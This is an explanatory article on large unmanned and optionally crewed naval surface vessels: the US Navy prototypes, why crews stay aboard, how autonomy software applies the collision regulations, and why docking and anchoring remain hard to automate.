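# Why Navies Still Want People Aboard Large Unmanned Surface Vessels

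## What is a large unmanned surface vessel, and how unmanned is it?

An unmanned surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that can operate without people aboard. Many USVs are small craft that a warship carries and launches. A large USV is too big for another ship to carry, so it leaves from a pier and crosses open ocean under its own power. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), a briefing for Congress, compares the American ones in size to a large patrol craft and groups together the classes that the US Navy has called "large" and "medium". Prototypes have sailed since 2016, and the Navy began buying in quantity in September 2026. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026) reports an order for 30 ships from three firms, at an average of $40 million each, with the first due before the end of fiscal year 2027.

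The prototypes have not been fully unmanned. When Navy officials showed reporters one of them, Mariner, at Annapolis in August 2022, they warned the group not to be surprised by coffee pots and food on the counters. Breaking Defense's *Aboard the autonomous Mariner, the Navy’s latest unmanned surface ship* (2022) described the label "unmanned" as somewhat misleading for a ship with a small commercial crew, and preferred "optionally-manned". An optionally crewed ship, to use the newer term, can sail with or without people, so its builders give it a bridge and often somewhere to sleep. Australia named its own planned class, which was to follow an American design, the Large Optionally Crewed Surface Vessel.

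### Nobody aboard, remote control and autonomy

Strictly, "unmanned" means only that nobody is aboard, regardless of who or what is steering. An unmanned ship may have no autonomy at all and be under remote control, with a person ashore ordering every change of course over a radio link. Or it may be autonomous, meaning that its own software senses its surroundings, decides what to do and steers without a human order for each action. A ship can also be autonomous with a full crew aboard.

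The difference between remote control and autonomy matters most when the radio link fails. A remotely controlled ship can then at best stop. In its 2025 request for designs, which the Congressional Research Service reprints, the Navy said it especially wanted a vessel that could safely continue its mission after losing contact with the control station, and could avoid collisions while forbidden to transmit. A ship would need autonomy to do this.

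Autonomy is more than an autopilot, which most merchant ships have. An autopilot holds a heading or follows a plotted line, even into another vessel, unless an officer intervenes. Autonomy, as the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command describes it, goes beyond crossing the ocean in a straight line and includes avoiding collisions and following the rules of the sea.

On an early voyage from the Gulf Coast to California, an Overlord ship (the Overlord prototypes are the larger of the Navy's two groups) moved autonomously about 97% of the time, according to DefenceTalk. It had a crew on board throughout, while sailors of Surface Development Squadron One commanded the mission remotely. When its sister ship Nomad made the passage in 2021, the U.S. Navy counted 4,421 nautical miles, 98% of them in autonomous mode, and noted that both ships had gone through the Panama Canal in manual mode. The remaining 2%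 is about 88 miles, and the canal would account for about half of that. These percentages measure how much of a voyage the software steered, and most of an ocean passage is open water. They don't show whether the ship could have sailed without a crew.

Sea Hunter, a smaller prototype, came much closer to being literally unmanned. In January 2019 it navigated from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back without a crew, though a crewed escort vessel was within reach. Shephard Media reports that people from the escort boarded it very briefly to check the electrical and propulsion systems.

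According to an article reposted by the Alaska Veterans Museum, people who use "uncrewed" and "autonomous" interchangeably lose sight of the sailors who still run the craft from elsewhere. The article describes getting sailors off the ship as only half of the solution, and reducing the number needed to operate it as the harder half. Having a dozen people on shore watch a ship with nobody aboard may be well worth doing, but it moves the crew without saving labor.

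Ships range from crewed ones with an autopilot to ones with no place for people aboard. An optionally crewed ship has software that can steer it and a bridge from which a person can take over. Sea Hunter is closer to the unmanned end. It has room inside for people to do maintenance but not to live, and its designers made the control station for its early trials removable. The 180-foot USX-1 Defiant is at the far end, designed from the keel up without a place for people, according to another article reposted by the Alaska Veterans Museum. Defiant came out of the No Manning Required Ship program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-shot research. A Navy engineer told Breaking Defense that the goal was a year under way without maintenance.

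### The American ships

The smaller pair, Sea Hunter and its sister Seahawk, each displace about 142 metric tons fully loaded. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research developed them, originally to trail submarines, and the Navy took them over for experiments. According to the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025), they support anti-submarine warfare and act as distributed sensor platforms, extending what a crewed ship can detect. They have lately gone beyond experiments. A company statement in Ocean News' *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC* describes Seahawk as the first medium USV to deploy operationally with a carrier strike group, in this case the USS Theodore Roosevelt's.

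The Overlord ships are nearly five times as heavy, at about 673 metric tons, and most of them began as something else. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office started the program, and its first phase, as the U.S. Navy records, converted two commercial fast supply vessels of the kind that serve offshore oil rigs. These became Ranger and Nomad. Mariner has the same ancestry, but the Navy bought it half-built and could still change parts of the design. Vanguard is no conversion at all. Austal USA built it in Alabama, and at its launch the U.S. Navy (2024) called it the service's first USV purpose-built for autonomous operation from the keel up. (The Navy also describes Sea Hunter and Seahawk as purpose-built, so the "first" presumably excludes ships that began with DARPA.)

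| Ship | Length | How it began | Status in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Hunter | 135 ft (41 m) | Purpose-built for DARPA | In San Diego |
| Seahawk | 135 ft (41 m) | Purpose-built, as Sea Hunter's sister | In San Diego |
| Ranger | 194 ft (59 m) | Converted supply vessel | In Port Hueneme, California |
| Nomad | 194 ft (59 m) | Converted supply vessel | Retired |
| Mariner | 194 ft (59 m) | Supply vessel, bought half-built | In Port Hueneme, California |
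| Vanguard | 205 ft (62 m) | Purpose-built for the Navy | Under construction |

The U.S. Navy's *Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessels (OUSV)* (2025) describes the group's job as informing the technical development of later USVs and working out tactics for them. These are test ships, and no two are quite alike because the Navy wanted to try different machinery and software. Seapower's *Navy Ready to Christen New Overlord USV ‘Mariner’* lists that ship's equipment as three radars working in different bands, cameras covering six sides of the ship, satellite communications, and five diesel engines driving five water jets. Each engine has three oil filters where one would normally be enough, so that a spare is already in line if one clogs when no engineer is aboard to change it. Four of the prototypes, Mariner, Ranger, Sea Hunter and Seahawk, crossed the Pacific in 2023–24 in the first overseas deployment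 of American USVs.

### Why there were people aboard

Press accounts put the crew of an Overlord ship at six, which is small by any naval standard. Six people could probably manage because the design was based on supply vessels that were already significantly automated, as Seapower notes of Mariner's type. The crew were not mainly Navy sailors. Contractors operate the Overlord ships together with a Navy squadron, and Mariner's crew included two merchant marine captains.

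The crew's routine work was to take the ship from port to port, help with the experiments, and refuel. Rear Admiral Casey Moton, who then ran the Navy's unmanned maritime programs, says in Professional Mariner's *Gulf Craft-built crewboat joins Navy's unmanned fleet* that the Navy puts humans aboard to refuel "because it's a complex operation", while researchers look for a way to do it without them. But the crew was there mainly because the Navy wanted to find out where the autonomy software failed, and was testing it on a ship of nearly 700 tons in waters shared with other vessels. Shephard Media describes the crews on the prototypes as there to monitor the craft and, if necessary, intervene.

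The vessel master has that responsibility. The master is a qualified mariner who watches what the autonomy is doing and may switch it off. On Mariner, pressing a large red button between the two captains' seats stops everything the ship is doing and returns manual control to the captain within about two seconds. The master doesn't have to wait for the software to report a fault, and can press the button because of a bad feeling about an approaching ferry.

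Navy officials told Breaking Defense that newer captains, who have less faith in the software, press the button most. If so, each press reflects both the software's behavior and the captain's trust in it. A maneuver that alarms a captain in his first week might not bother him by his tenth. A cautious newcomer may stop a ship that was in no danger, while an experienced captain may let the software keep running when he should stop it.

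A remote supervisor, unlike a vessel master, watches one or more USVs from shore or from another ship and can take control from there. During the 2022 Rim of the Pacific exercise, Sea Hunter and Seahawk each had a destroyer as its controlling ship. When one of the destroyers unexpectedly had to leave the exercise, the Navy moved control of its USV to an operations center ashore, according to Defense Daily. That flexibility is an advantage of remote supervision, but the supervisor depends on the radio link and cannot walk down to the engine room.

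### What navies want them for

The US Navy is interested in large USVs because it wants to spread its weapons and sensors across more ships, so that it loses less if an enemy sinks one. It calls this approach Distributed Maritime Operations. Destroyers are too expensive to build in large numbers. A ship without people should be cheaper because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, its designers can leave out the spaces and equipment that people need. It can also stay out on long, dull patrols that would exhaust a crew. Early estimates put the cost of running the unmanned Sea Hunter at $15,000 to $20,000 a day, against about $700,000 for a destroyer. A destroyer does far more, so the comparison favors the USV only for jobs that the smaller ship can do.

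In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, their testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Gassler and Trinque (2026) said that medium USVs could take on more risk than crewed ships. This means a commander can send one where he expects to lose it. The two officials wanted USVs to scout, screen and harass alongside crewed warships rather than replace them, and the crewed ships would keep command of the USVs in the hardest fighting.

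A USV's role would depend on its cargo. The Navy plans to carry sensors, communication relays, supplies or weapons in standard shipping containers on the deck, so that the same ship can do different jobs in different months. Mariner has room for two 20-foot containers and four 40-foot ones. The most likely weapon is a containerized four-cell launcher that can fire Standard Missile-6s and Tomahawks. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2023) describes an older, more ambitious plan for a corvette-sized Large USV with 16 to 32 missile tubes, and suggests that "optionally or lightly manned" would be a more accurate name for it.

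Putting people aboard weakens most of these arguments. Six mariners need bunks, a galley, fresh water and lifesaving gear, and a commander cannot treat their ship as expendable. The Navy has still wanted to keep the option, and its 2025 request for designs included accommodation for eight people for up to 14 days among its lowest-priority features. But that December, Congress barred the Navy from contracting for the first batch until the Secretary certified that the ships would be purpose-built to operate "without human support systems", which would seem to rule out such accommodation.

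Until 2025 the Navy planned separate Large and Medium USV classes. That year it merged them into the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC), which it announced on July 28 (Navy Times, 2026). In March 2026 it replaced MASC with a "marketplace" for medium USVs, in which companies develop ships largely at their own risk and the Navy buys or leases from those that succeed in trials at sea (DefenseScoop, 2026). The 30 ships ordered in September are the first purchase under that scheme. The Navy still uses "medium" as an official label but no longer uses "large", although the new ships build on work from both classes.

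Whatever it is called, and with or without a crew, a large USV must follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), the 1972 traffic rules that determine, among other things, which of two approaching vessels must keep clear. The drafters wrote them with people on the bridge in mind, and an article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that remotely piloted USVs do not comply with the current rules.

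## How does such a ship decide to avoid a collision?

The COLREGs require a watch officer to keep a look-out, judge whether there is a risk of collision, work out which ship must keep clear, act, and check that the action worked. Software on an autonomous ship follows much the same sequence. It detects objects, joins the detections into tracks of moving vessels, predicts how close each one will come, identifies which rule applies, changes course or speed, and monitors the result. The best-documented methods come from university research, mostly on civilian ships, and the software aboard the Navy's prototypes may differ in detail.

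### From echoes to tracks

Beyond a few miles the ship depends mainly on radar, which sends out radio pulses and uses their echoes to measure an object's range and bearing. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two usual kinds. S-band radar uses longer waves and works better in bad weather, while X-band radar shows small targets such as boats and buoys more clearly but loses signal strength in rain and snow. Both also pick up echoes from waves, known as sea clutter. An X-band set can separate two objects at the same range only if their bearings differ by at least half a degree to a degree. One degree at 6 nautical miles is about 190 meters, so two fishing boats working side by side might appear as one echo.

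Cameras show what kind of vessel is there and which way it is pointing, but haze, rain, glare and darkness can obscure the view. Thermal cameras work at night but have far fewer pixels. The ship also receives Automatic Identification System (AIS) signals, radio broadcasts in which vessels report their name, size, position, course and speed. AIS has a long range and weather hardly affects it. But it depends on what the other vessel sends, and Liu and colleagues list switched-off transmitters and false signals among its weaknesses. Small boats often have no transmitter at all.

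The software needs several sweeps of the radar to estimate a ship's course and speed, because a single echo carries no information about movement. On each sweep, it has to match new echoes with old ones. It also has to work out whether a radar echo and an AIS report from roughly the same place belong to the same ship. A wrong match can produce two tracks for one ship or one track for two ships. The second mistake is more dangerous because the software makes no prediction for the ship it has missed.

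The designer also has to choose how strong an echo must be before the software treats it as a vessel. With a low threshold, the ship will steer around false contacts such as waves and rain clouds, while a high threshold removes them but may also remove a wooden boat. Rule 7 of the COLREGs, reprinted in NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026), does not resolve this trade-off, because it requires a vessel in any doubt to assume that there is a risk of collision but also forbids assumptions based on "scanty" radar information. An officer can check with binoculars. Software can point a camera along the bearing or wait for more radar sweeps, but the contact gets closer while it waits.

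### Predicting how close the ships will come

For each track the software calculates the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the smallest distance the two vessels will reach if neither changes course or speed, and the time left until then (TCPA). Let r be the contact's position relative to "own ship", as mariners call the ship doing the calculation, in miles east and miles north. Let w be the contact's velocity minus own ship's velocity. Then

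TCPA = −(r · w) / |w|²

CPA = |r + w × TCPA|

The dot means multiplying the two east parts together, multiplying the two north parts together, and adding the results. The bars mean the length of what is between them. A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point and are moving apart.

Suppose own ship steers north at 15 knots. A contact 6 nautical miles away, 45 degrees on the starboard (right-hand) bow, steers west at 15 knots. Its position r is (4.24, 4.24). Own ship's velocity is (0, 15) and the contact's is (−15, 0), so w is (−15, −15). Then r · w is −127.3 and |w|² is 450, so TCPA is 0.283 hours, or about 17 minutes. In that time the relative motion carries the contact 4.24 miles west and 4.24 miles south, onto own ship, so CPA is zero. An officer on the bridge would see the contact stay at 45 degrees on the bow and grow larger. Under Rule 7, there is a risk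 of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change.

If own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at once, its velocity becomes (7.5, 13.0) and w becomes (−22.5, −13.0). CPA rises to about 1.55 miles, and own ship passes behind the contact. If own ship waits until the contact is 2 miles away, fewer than 6 minutes remain, and the same turn gives a CPA of only about 0.5 miles. The table ignores the time the ship takes to turn.

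| Range when own ship turns | Time left before the turn | CPA after a 30-degree turn | Turn needed for a 1-mile CPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | 17 minutes | 1.55 miles | 19 degrees |
| 4 miles | 11 minutes | 1.04 miles | 29 degrees |
| 2 miles | 5.7 minutes | 0.52 miles | 60 degrees |

The two ships close at about 21 knots, so every minute spent confirming a track costs a little over a third of a mile.

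Both formulas also depend on an accurate track. If the software estimates the contact's course as 280 degrees when it is really 270, it will calculate a CPA of just over half a mile instead of zero. An alarm set to sound at half a mile would stay silent, even though the ships were going to collide.

Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, allow for errors in a contact's estimated position and velocity by treating the contact as bigger than it is. They add the largest position error they expect to its outline and the largest velocity error to its motion, and the software then rejects any course that might hit the enlarged shape. This rules out some courses that would have been safe, and in crowded water it may leave none.

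In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use a simulator to compute a set of states that a contact might reach. The simulator includes the effects of disturbances such as waves, which they measured on real vessels. A condition such as "there is a risk of collision" then has a lowest and a highest score over that set. If even the lowest score is positive, the condition holds wherever in the set the contact turns out to be. The guarantee is statistical because the set comes from a limited number of simulated runs. On model vessels 1.0 and 2.6 meters long, the method detected risk better than a commonly used risk measure, especially in waves.

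### Deciding which rule applies

When CPA and TCPA both fall below set thresholds, the software classifies the encounter. The COLREGs have rules for three kinds of encounter between two power-driven vessels in sight of each other. A ship overtaking another keeps clear of it. Two ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard. When two ships cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel and must keep clear. The other ship is the stand-on vessel and holds its course and speed. In the worked example, own ship gives way.

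The boundaries between these encounters are partly the programmer's choice. Patil and colleagues note that the rules give no angle at which a meeting counts as head-on. They use 5 degrees either side of the bow, while some earlier studies used 15, and Dietrich and colleagues use 10. Suppose a vessel on a collision course approaches from 10 degrees on the port (left-hand) bow. With a 15-degree limit this is a head-on meeting and own ship must turn to starboard, but with a 5-degree limit the vessel is crossing from the left and own ship must hold its course.

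Waves make this worse because they swing the bow back and forth, so a contact near a boundary may switch repeatedly between classes. Dietrich and colleagues therefore require an encounter to persist before the ship has to act. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) similarly requires an encounter to last at least as long as the ship's reaction time. Waiting prevents needless turns, but it uses up some of the distance the ship needs to turn effectively.

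Which vessel gives way depends on what each is doing as well as on their positions and courses. Under Rule 18, a power-driven vessel keeps clear of one that is fishing, but only if the fishing gear restricts the other vessel's maneuverability, as nets and trawls do but trolling lines do not. An unmanned ship can therefore have different duties toward two identical boats on identical courses. Radar cannot tell those boats apart, though a camera might in daylight and at short range.

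Rules 11 to 18 apply only to vessels that are "in sight of one another". A ship that appears on radar in thick fog is not in sight, so neither vessel is the give-way or stand-on vessel. Software therefore has to judge how far it would be possible to see before it can choose a rule.

### Rules without numbers

*Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) explains that it is generally difficult to tell whether a maneuver complied with the COLREGs because they contain few measurable quantities. In 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous cargo ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the code requires autonomous vessels to follow the existing COLREGs, so developers cannot simply wait for more exact rules.

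Under Rule 8, a maneuver to avoid collision should be made in "ample time" and be large enough to be "readily apparent" to the other ship, not a string of small alterations. Rule 16, in the US inland version reprinted by OpenJurist's *subpart ii*, adds that the give-way vessel must take "early and substantial" action where it can. A programmer has to replace each phrase with a number. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) uses one angle and two time limits. Once an encounter has persisted, the give-way vessel must change course by at least the set angle within the first limit and remove the risk of collision by the second.

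This lets a computer check compliance, but the programmer chooses the figures. A 30-degree turn may be obvious to someone watching the ship in daylight but much less obvious on a radar screen. The amount of time considered "ample" in the open Pacific would be impossible to allow in a strait where ships first come into view at 3 miles.

Rule 17 governs the stand-on vessel. According to the US inland text on FindLaw, that vessel must at first keep its course and speed. It may act once it becomes "apparent" that the other ship is not taking appropriate action, and it must act when the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained that the new rule let the stand-on vessel maneuver somewhat sooner than the old one had.

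Software can use the two ships' positions and turning ability to estimate when the stand-on ship must act, although it may have to guess how fast the other ship can turn. Deciding when the stand-on ship may first act is harder to code because it depends on what the other ship's crew intends. A give-way vessel that has not turned yet may be about to turn, or may have nobody looking out. If the stand-on ship acts too soon, it abandons the steady course that the other crew was counting on, but if it waits, it may face an emergency.

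The worked example shows how two ships can remain on a collision course if both act at once. Own ship waits until the range is 2 miles and turns 30 degrees to starboard. The officer on the contact, who has watched an unchanging bearing for about 11 minutes, turns 30 degrees to port at the same moment. The two turns cancel exactly, so the closest point of approach returns to zero, with about 4 minutes left before collision. Rule 17 discourages the officer's turn because his is the stand-on vessel and own ship is on its port side.

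Rule 2 is the hardest to code because it has no fixed content. It holds ship and crew responsible for neglecting any precaution required by the "ordinary practice of seamen", and lets a vessel depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. Programmers have made progress on the second part. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance* includes a formal emergency rule, and ranking collision avoidance above the encounter rules is easy enough. Good seamanship is harder to code. An officer who sees a yacht race ahead may slow down or go around it long before any single yacht has a worrying CPA. A formula for pairs of ships would not produce that decision, and listing every such precaution in advance would be difficult.

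### When three ships meet

The encounter rules also cover only two ships at a time. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ship with one vessel overtaking it and another crossing from starboard. The ship must hold its course for the first vessel but turn for the second, and the COLREGs don't rank one duty above the other.

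Lercher and colleagues keep the ranking that the law provides, which puts collision avoidance first, and leave the other duties unranked. Each simulated ship has a list of possible paths. The software looks for combinations of paths in which no ship could do better under the rules by changing its own path alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium. In tests on seven encounters of two to four ships, none of the ships collided, and a ship broke a rule only when keeping it would have meant doing worse on a rule of equal or higher rank.

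In one test, three ships approached so that each had to give way to one neighbor and stand on (hold its course and speed) for the other. All three turned to starboard, so none of them stood on. Each ship had 41 paths to choose from. Only two would have satisfied its duty to stand on, and on both it would have given way less well. In a four-ship encounter, one vessel failed to give way to a fishing boat because of its other obligations. The method can show afterward why a ship broke each rule, which would be useful to an investigator.

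This method is not yet ready for use at sea. Each ship commits to a complete path before the encounter starts, and the largest case has 164,934 combinations to search. The ships also exchange proposals until they agree, but a trawler without the software would send none, nor would a naval vessel under orders not to transmit.

### Choosing the maneuver

Older rule-based programs are simpler. They detect an encounter, look up the rule, and carry out the maneuver it requires. Anyone who reads such a program can see why the ship turned. Some simulators act on whichever conflict they detect first, which works for two ships but may steer the ship toward a third.

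Optimizing methods compare many possible maneuvers and pick the one with the best score. Patil and colleagues use velocity obstacles. A contact's velocity obstacle is the set of speeds and courses that would lead own ship into a collision with it if both then held steady. On a diagram of all possible velocities, this set forms a cone. The software excludes the cone for every nearby contact. Where the COLREGs call for a turn to one side, it also excludes velocities on the other side of the cone. Patil and colleagues add shallow water as further obstacles. The software then picks the remaining velocity closest to the one originally planned.

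Patil and colleagues tested this method in two simulations, one with a head-on ship and one with both a head-on and a crossing ship. The smallest separations were 552 and 597 meters, or about 0.3 nautical miles. Each calculation took less than 6 milliseconds, so computing time was not a problem. But two cases are too few to show how often the method would fail. The scoring also favors the smallest turn that avoids the collision, because it always picks the velocity nearest to the original one, whereas Rule 8 calls for a turn that others will notice. The method restricts which way the ship may turn but sets no minimum size for the turn.

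If no velocity satisfies every limit, the software stops the ship. Rule 8 allows a vessel to slow down or stop to avoid a collision or gain time. However, zero is also a velocity, so stopping must break at least one limit too. It may well be the least bad choice, but it doesn't guarantee safety, and a heavy ship needs time to stop.

Another family of optimizers, called model predictive control, plans a stretch of the voyage ahead, accounting for how the ship responds to its rudder and engines. It replans every few moments using new information. Patil and colleagues note that the computation grows with the traffic and with how far ahead the method plans.

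In learned methods, a program learns how to maneuver through training instead of following steps that a person wrote out. Müller and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network controlled a simulated ship over millions of steps. It received rewards for progress toward a goal and penalties for breaking the rules or getting too close to another vessel. They then ran a second program that searched for lawful ways to steer the other ship that would make the network break a rule.

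The ordinary network complied with the COLREGs 95.7% of the time across 10,000 random scenarios, but most of those scenarios contained no encounter that called for a maneuver. When an encounter did call for a maneuver, the network complied 78.3% of the time, and in the scenarios that the search program had found, it complied only 35.9% of the time. Any claim that a ship follows the COLREGs in 95% of cases should therefore include how many of those cases required a maneuver.

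Müller and colleagues then trained new networks on the failures. Compliance in real encounters rose to about 90% on random scenarios and 72 to 73% on the difficult ones, but the new networks reached their goal in only about 45% of random scenarios, down from 75%. Even the best of them broke a rule in roughly one in four difficult encounters, though each involved only one other ship, which obeyed its own rules. The networks also had that ship's exact position, whereas a real ship would have to work from radar tracks.

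The approaches can be combined. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance* writes the rules in formal logic and uses them to limit what a learned controller may do. The result can only be as good as the formal version of the rules, including the thresholds people chose for it. Dietrich and colleagues ran the strongest of these tests for the effects of real water, using small models to check whether the software recognized an encounter. None of the 2025 and 2026 work described here put a full-size ship to sea.

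### Checking the result

Rule 8 requires a vessel to keep checking that its action is working until the other vessel is "past and clear". Software does this by repeating the whole sequence with fresh sensor data, ten times a second in Patil and colleagues' program.

Constant recalculation can also make the ship weave. After the early turn in the worked example, CPA is 1.55 miles and the danger appears to be over. A program that keeps no record of why it turned might then go back to its original course. If it did so after one minute, CPA would fall to about 0.1 miles, and the program would have to turn away again. People on the other ship would see a succession of small alterations, which vessels should avoid under Rule 8. Designers can prevent this by making the software hold its new course until the contact has passed. But the software must still be able to abandon the maneuver if the contact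 does something unexpected, such as turning the same way.

### Why a lawful maneuver can still surprise people

Mariners predict one another's behavior from habit as well as from the rules. In *COLREGS and Uncertainty*, a discussion on the gCaptain forum for professional seafarers, one contributor suggests that a professional will probably plan to act at a specific distance, while an amateur goes by comfort or fear. Another asks whether a ship must stand on when the other is 16 miles away and, if not, when the obligation starts. The COLREGs don't specify a distance for this. A ship whose software turns at 2 miles may comply with the rules as its programmer read them and still alarm an officer who expected it to turn at 5.

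More ships mean more possible lawful outcomes. In the three-ship test, Lercher and colleagues counted 102 equilibria under the rules alone. When they added the goal of getting each ship to its destination by a short route, the number fell to 17. An officer aboard one of those ships could be certain that the other two were obeying the law and still not know which way they would go.

A false contact causes a different kind of surprise. If the unmanned ship's radar shows a rain cloud as a possible vessel, the ship may turn away, because Rule 7 requires caution when there is doubt. An officer on a nearby ship who sees no reason for the turn may think it is a response to his own ship and change course accordingly.

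Human officers also make maneuvers that puzzle other ships, but another officer can radio them and ask why. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) warns that neural networks are hard to interpret, which makes a ship's actions difficult for remote operators and nearby seafarers to predict. It recommends giving remote operators displays that trace each maneuver to the rule behind it, and creating a standard way for ships to broadcast their planned routes and intentions to others nearby. When a naval ship has orders to stay silent, though, other mariners could judge its intentions only from its movements.

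## Which maneuvers are still given to people, and what makes them hard?

According to Defense Daily (2021), Captain Pete Small, who then managed the Navy's unmanned maritime programs, said in January 2021 that the Navy knew its medium USV could not yet leave the pier, return to it, refuel or anchor without people. The reported list did not include avoiding other ships in open water. Seapower's *Navy Discusses Plans for Limited Optional Manning for Large and Medium USVs* describes the planned ship as having a pilot house, where someone could stand and steer for these short jobs, but no berths.

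In practice, people have taken control before the ship reaches the pier. Commander Jeremiah Daley led the division that took four prototypes across the Pacific in 2023. Defense News' *Navy brings unmanned vessels to Japan to bolster fleet integration* (2023) paraphrases him as saying that the ships stayed in fully autonomous mode as much as practical, but were always under manned control when coming in and out of ports, which would include the harbor entrance and channel as well as the berth. Ranger and Mariner had a master mariner on the bridge around the clock, who presumably did the steering. Defense News mentions no such watch on Sea Hunter and Seahawk, so whoever steered them into Yokosuka may have boarded to do so or worked from a console elsewhere.

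A hard maneuver can require a person's judgment, such as estimating how far a gust will push the bow, and it can also require manual work, such as throwing a line or connecting a hose. Better software can replace the judgment, but the manual work still requires either new machinery or someone else nearby to do it.

### Steering a slow ship

A rudder deflects the water that flows past it, and its force varies with the square of the water's speed. At 3 knots it has 4% of the force it has at 15, but wind and current don't weaken as the ship slows. To hold a straight track across a current, a ship has to point partly into it, at an angle whose sine is the current's speed divided by the ship's. The ship then moves slightly sideways and takes up more of the channel. The table gives the results for a ship of Ranger's length, 59 meters, in a 2-knot current straight across its track.

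| Ship's speed | Rudder force compared with 15 knots | Angle into the current | Extra channel width taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 knots | 100% | 8 degrees | 8 meters |
| 10 knots | 44% | 12 degrees | 12 meters |
| 5 knots | 11% | 24 degrees | 24 meters |
| 3 knots | 4% | 42 degrees | 39 meters |

A captain can regain some steering with a short burst of the propeller, which drives water over the rudder but also speeds up the ship. Mariner's water jets are better for this because they steer by swiveling the stream they pump out, which works even when the ship is standing still.

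Seawater is about 840 times as dense as air, so a 1-knot current pushes on each square meter of hull as hard as a 29-knot wind. But the wind acts on a larger area. If Ranger's side has about 300 square meters above the water, a 20-knot wind from abeam pushes on it with roughly 2 metric tons of force, and a 30-knot gust pushes with more than 4.

The ship then has to stop. The IMO's maneuvering standards, written for ships of 100 meters and more, allow up to 15 ship lengths for an emergency stop from full speed. By that standard, a ship of Ranger's length would be allowed nearly half a nautical mile. With the same braking force, stopping distance varies with the square of speed, so a stop from 5 knots takes about a ninth of the distance of a stop from 15. Captains approach a berth slowly partly for this reason and partly to limit the energy of any impact. An Overlord ship that touches the pier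 at half a knot has the energy of a family car at about 12 miles per hour, rising to that of the same car at nearly 50 if the ship is moving at 2 knots.

Docking combines all of this within a few ship lengths. The captain nearly stops the ship beside the berth, at an angle that will let the wind or current carry it alongside, or at least not spoil the approach. Conditions may change on the way in, because the current beside a pier often differs from the current in the channel, and a warehouse may shelter the stern while the bow is still in the wind. A deckhand throws a light line to the pier, where line handlers use it to haul across the heavy mooring lines and drop them over bollards. A line led aft from the bow stops the ship from sliding forward, and the captain can drive gently against it to swing the stern in.

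### Docking without a captain

Software seems able to make most of the judgments that docking requires. Satellite positioning can measure a sideways drift too slow for a person to notice, and a computer can adjust several thrusters many times a minute for as long as needed. Supply vessels like those the Navy converted for Overlord commonly use such a system, called dynamic positioning, to hold still beside an oil rig.

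In December 2018 Rolls-Royce and the Finnish operator Finferries sent the 54-meter car ferry Falco across its route in the Turku archipelago with 80 guests aboard, and the ship docked itself. On the way back a captain steered from a control center ashore. Docking is easier to automate on a ferry because it uses the same two berths all day, each built to fit its bow, and has thrusters at both ends. It may not need mooring lines either, since it can push against the ramp while the cars drive off. A naval ship that has to berth between two other ships in an unfamiliar port has none of these advantages.

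The strongest naval evidence comes from Defiant, the DARPA ship built with no space for people. According to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of its trials, Defiant used its autonomy system to dock and undock several times at Port Hueneme in September 2025, and to enter and leave the harbor. Docking and undocking are two of the four jobs on Small's list, and the harbor passage was always steered by people in 2023. The log omits the number of attempts and the wind and current, and Port Hueneme is the home of the Navy's unmanned ships. The tests show that a 180-foot ship can dock itself in a port its operators know well, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere in rougher conditions.

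Somebody also had to tie Defiant up. DARPA does not describe how, but presumably people on the pier did it. That would work well, since a port can supply line handlers for an hour and the ship would need no living space for them. It would still need fittings that they can reach from the pier, or a safe way for them to step aboard.

The trials on USNS Apalachicola, a fast transport catamaran that the Navy fitted with autonomy before delivery, are weaker evidence than they may sound. The U.S. Navy reported that the ship had navigated itself from point to point, practiced "vessel handling", and switched between manned and unmanned modes. It did not claim that the ship had docked itself, or say who was on the bridge. Navy Leaders' *First as USV docks with US warship while underway during RIMPAC 2026* (2026) reports that a drone boat called Typhoon docked itself in the flooded well deck of USS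 Essex in July 2026, while the warship was under way. But Typhoon is a small craft, and a well deck is built to receive small craft.

### Anchoring

Anchoring takes more seamanship than it appears to. An anchor holds a ship by digging into the seabed, and it digs in properly only if the chain pulls along the bottom. The crew therefore lets out a long chain, commonly five to seven times the water's depth. In 20 meters of water, a ship of Ranger's length with 120 meters of chain could swing around a circle about 350 meters across as the wind and tide change. The captain has to find a place where that circle contains no rocks, cables or other anchored ships.

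Software can do much of this. It can look up the depth and seabed type on a chart, calculate the circle, and detect from satellite positions that the ship has left it, which means the anchor is dragging. The physical work is harder to automate. On a conventional ship, sailors on the bow free the chain and control the brake as the chain runs out. They also watch the chain's angle and feel it for the shudder of an anchor skipping along the bottom. Motors and a tension sensor could take over in ordinary conditions, but if the anchor comes up wrapped in an old cable, someone usually has to go forward with tools.

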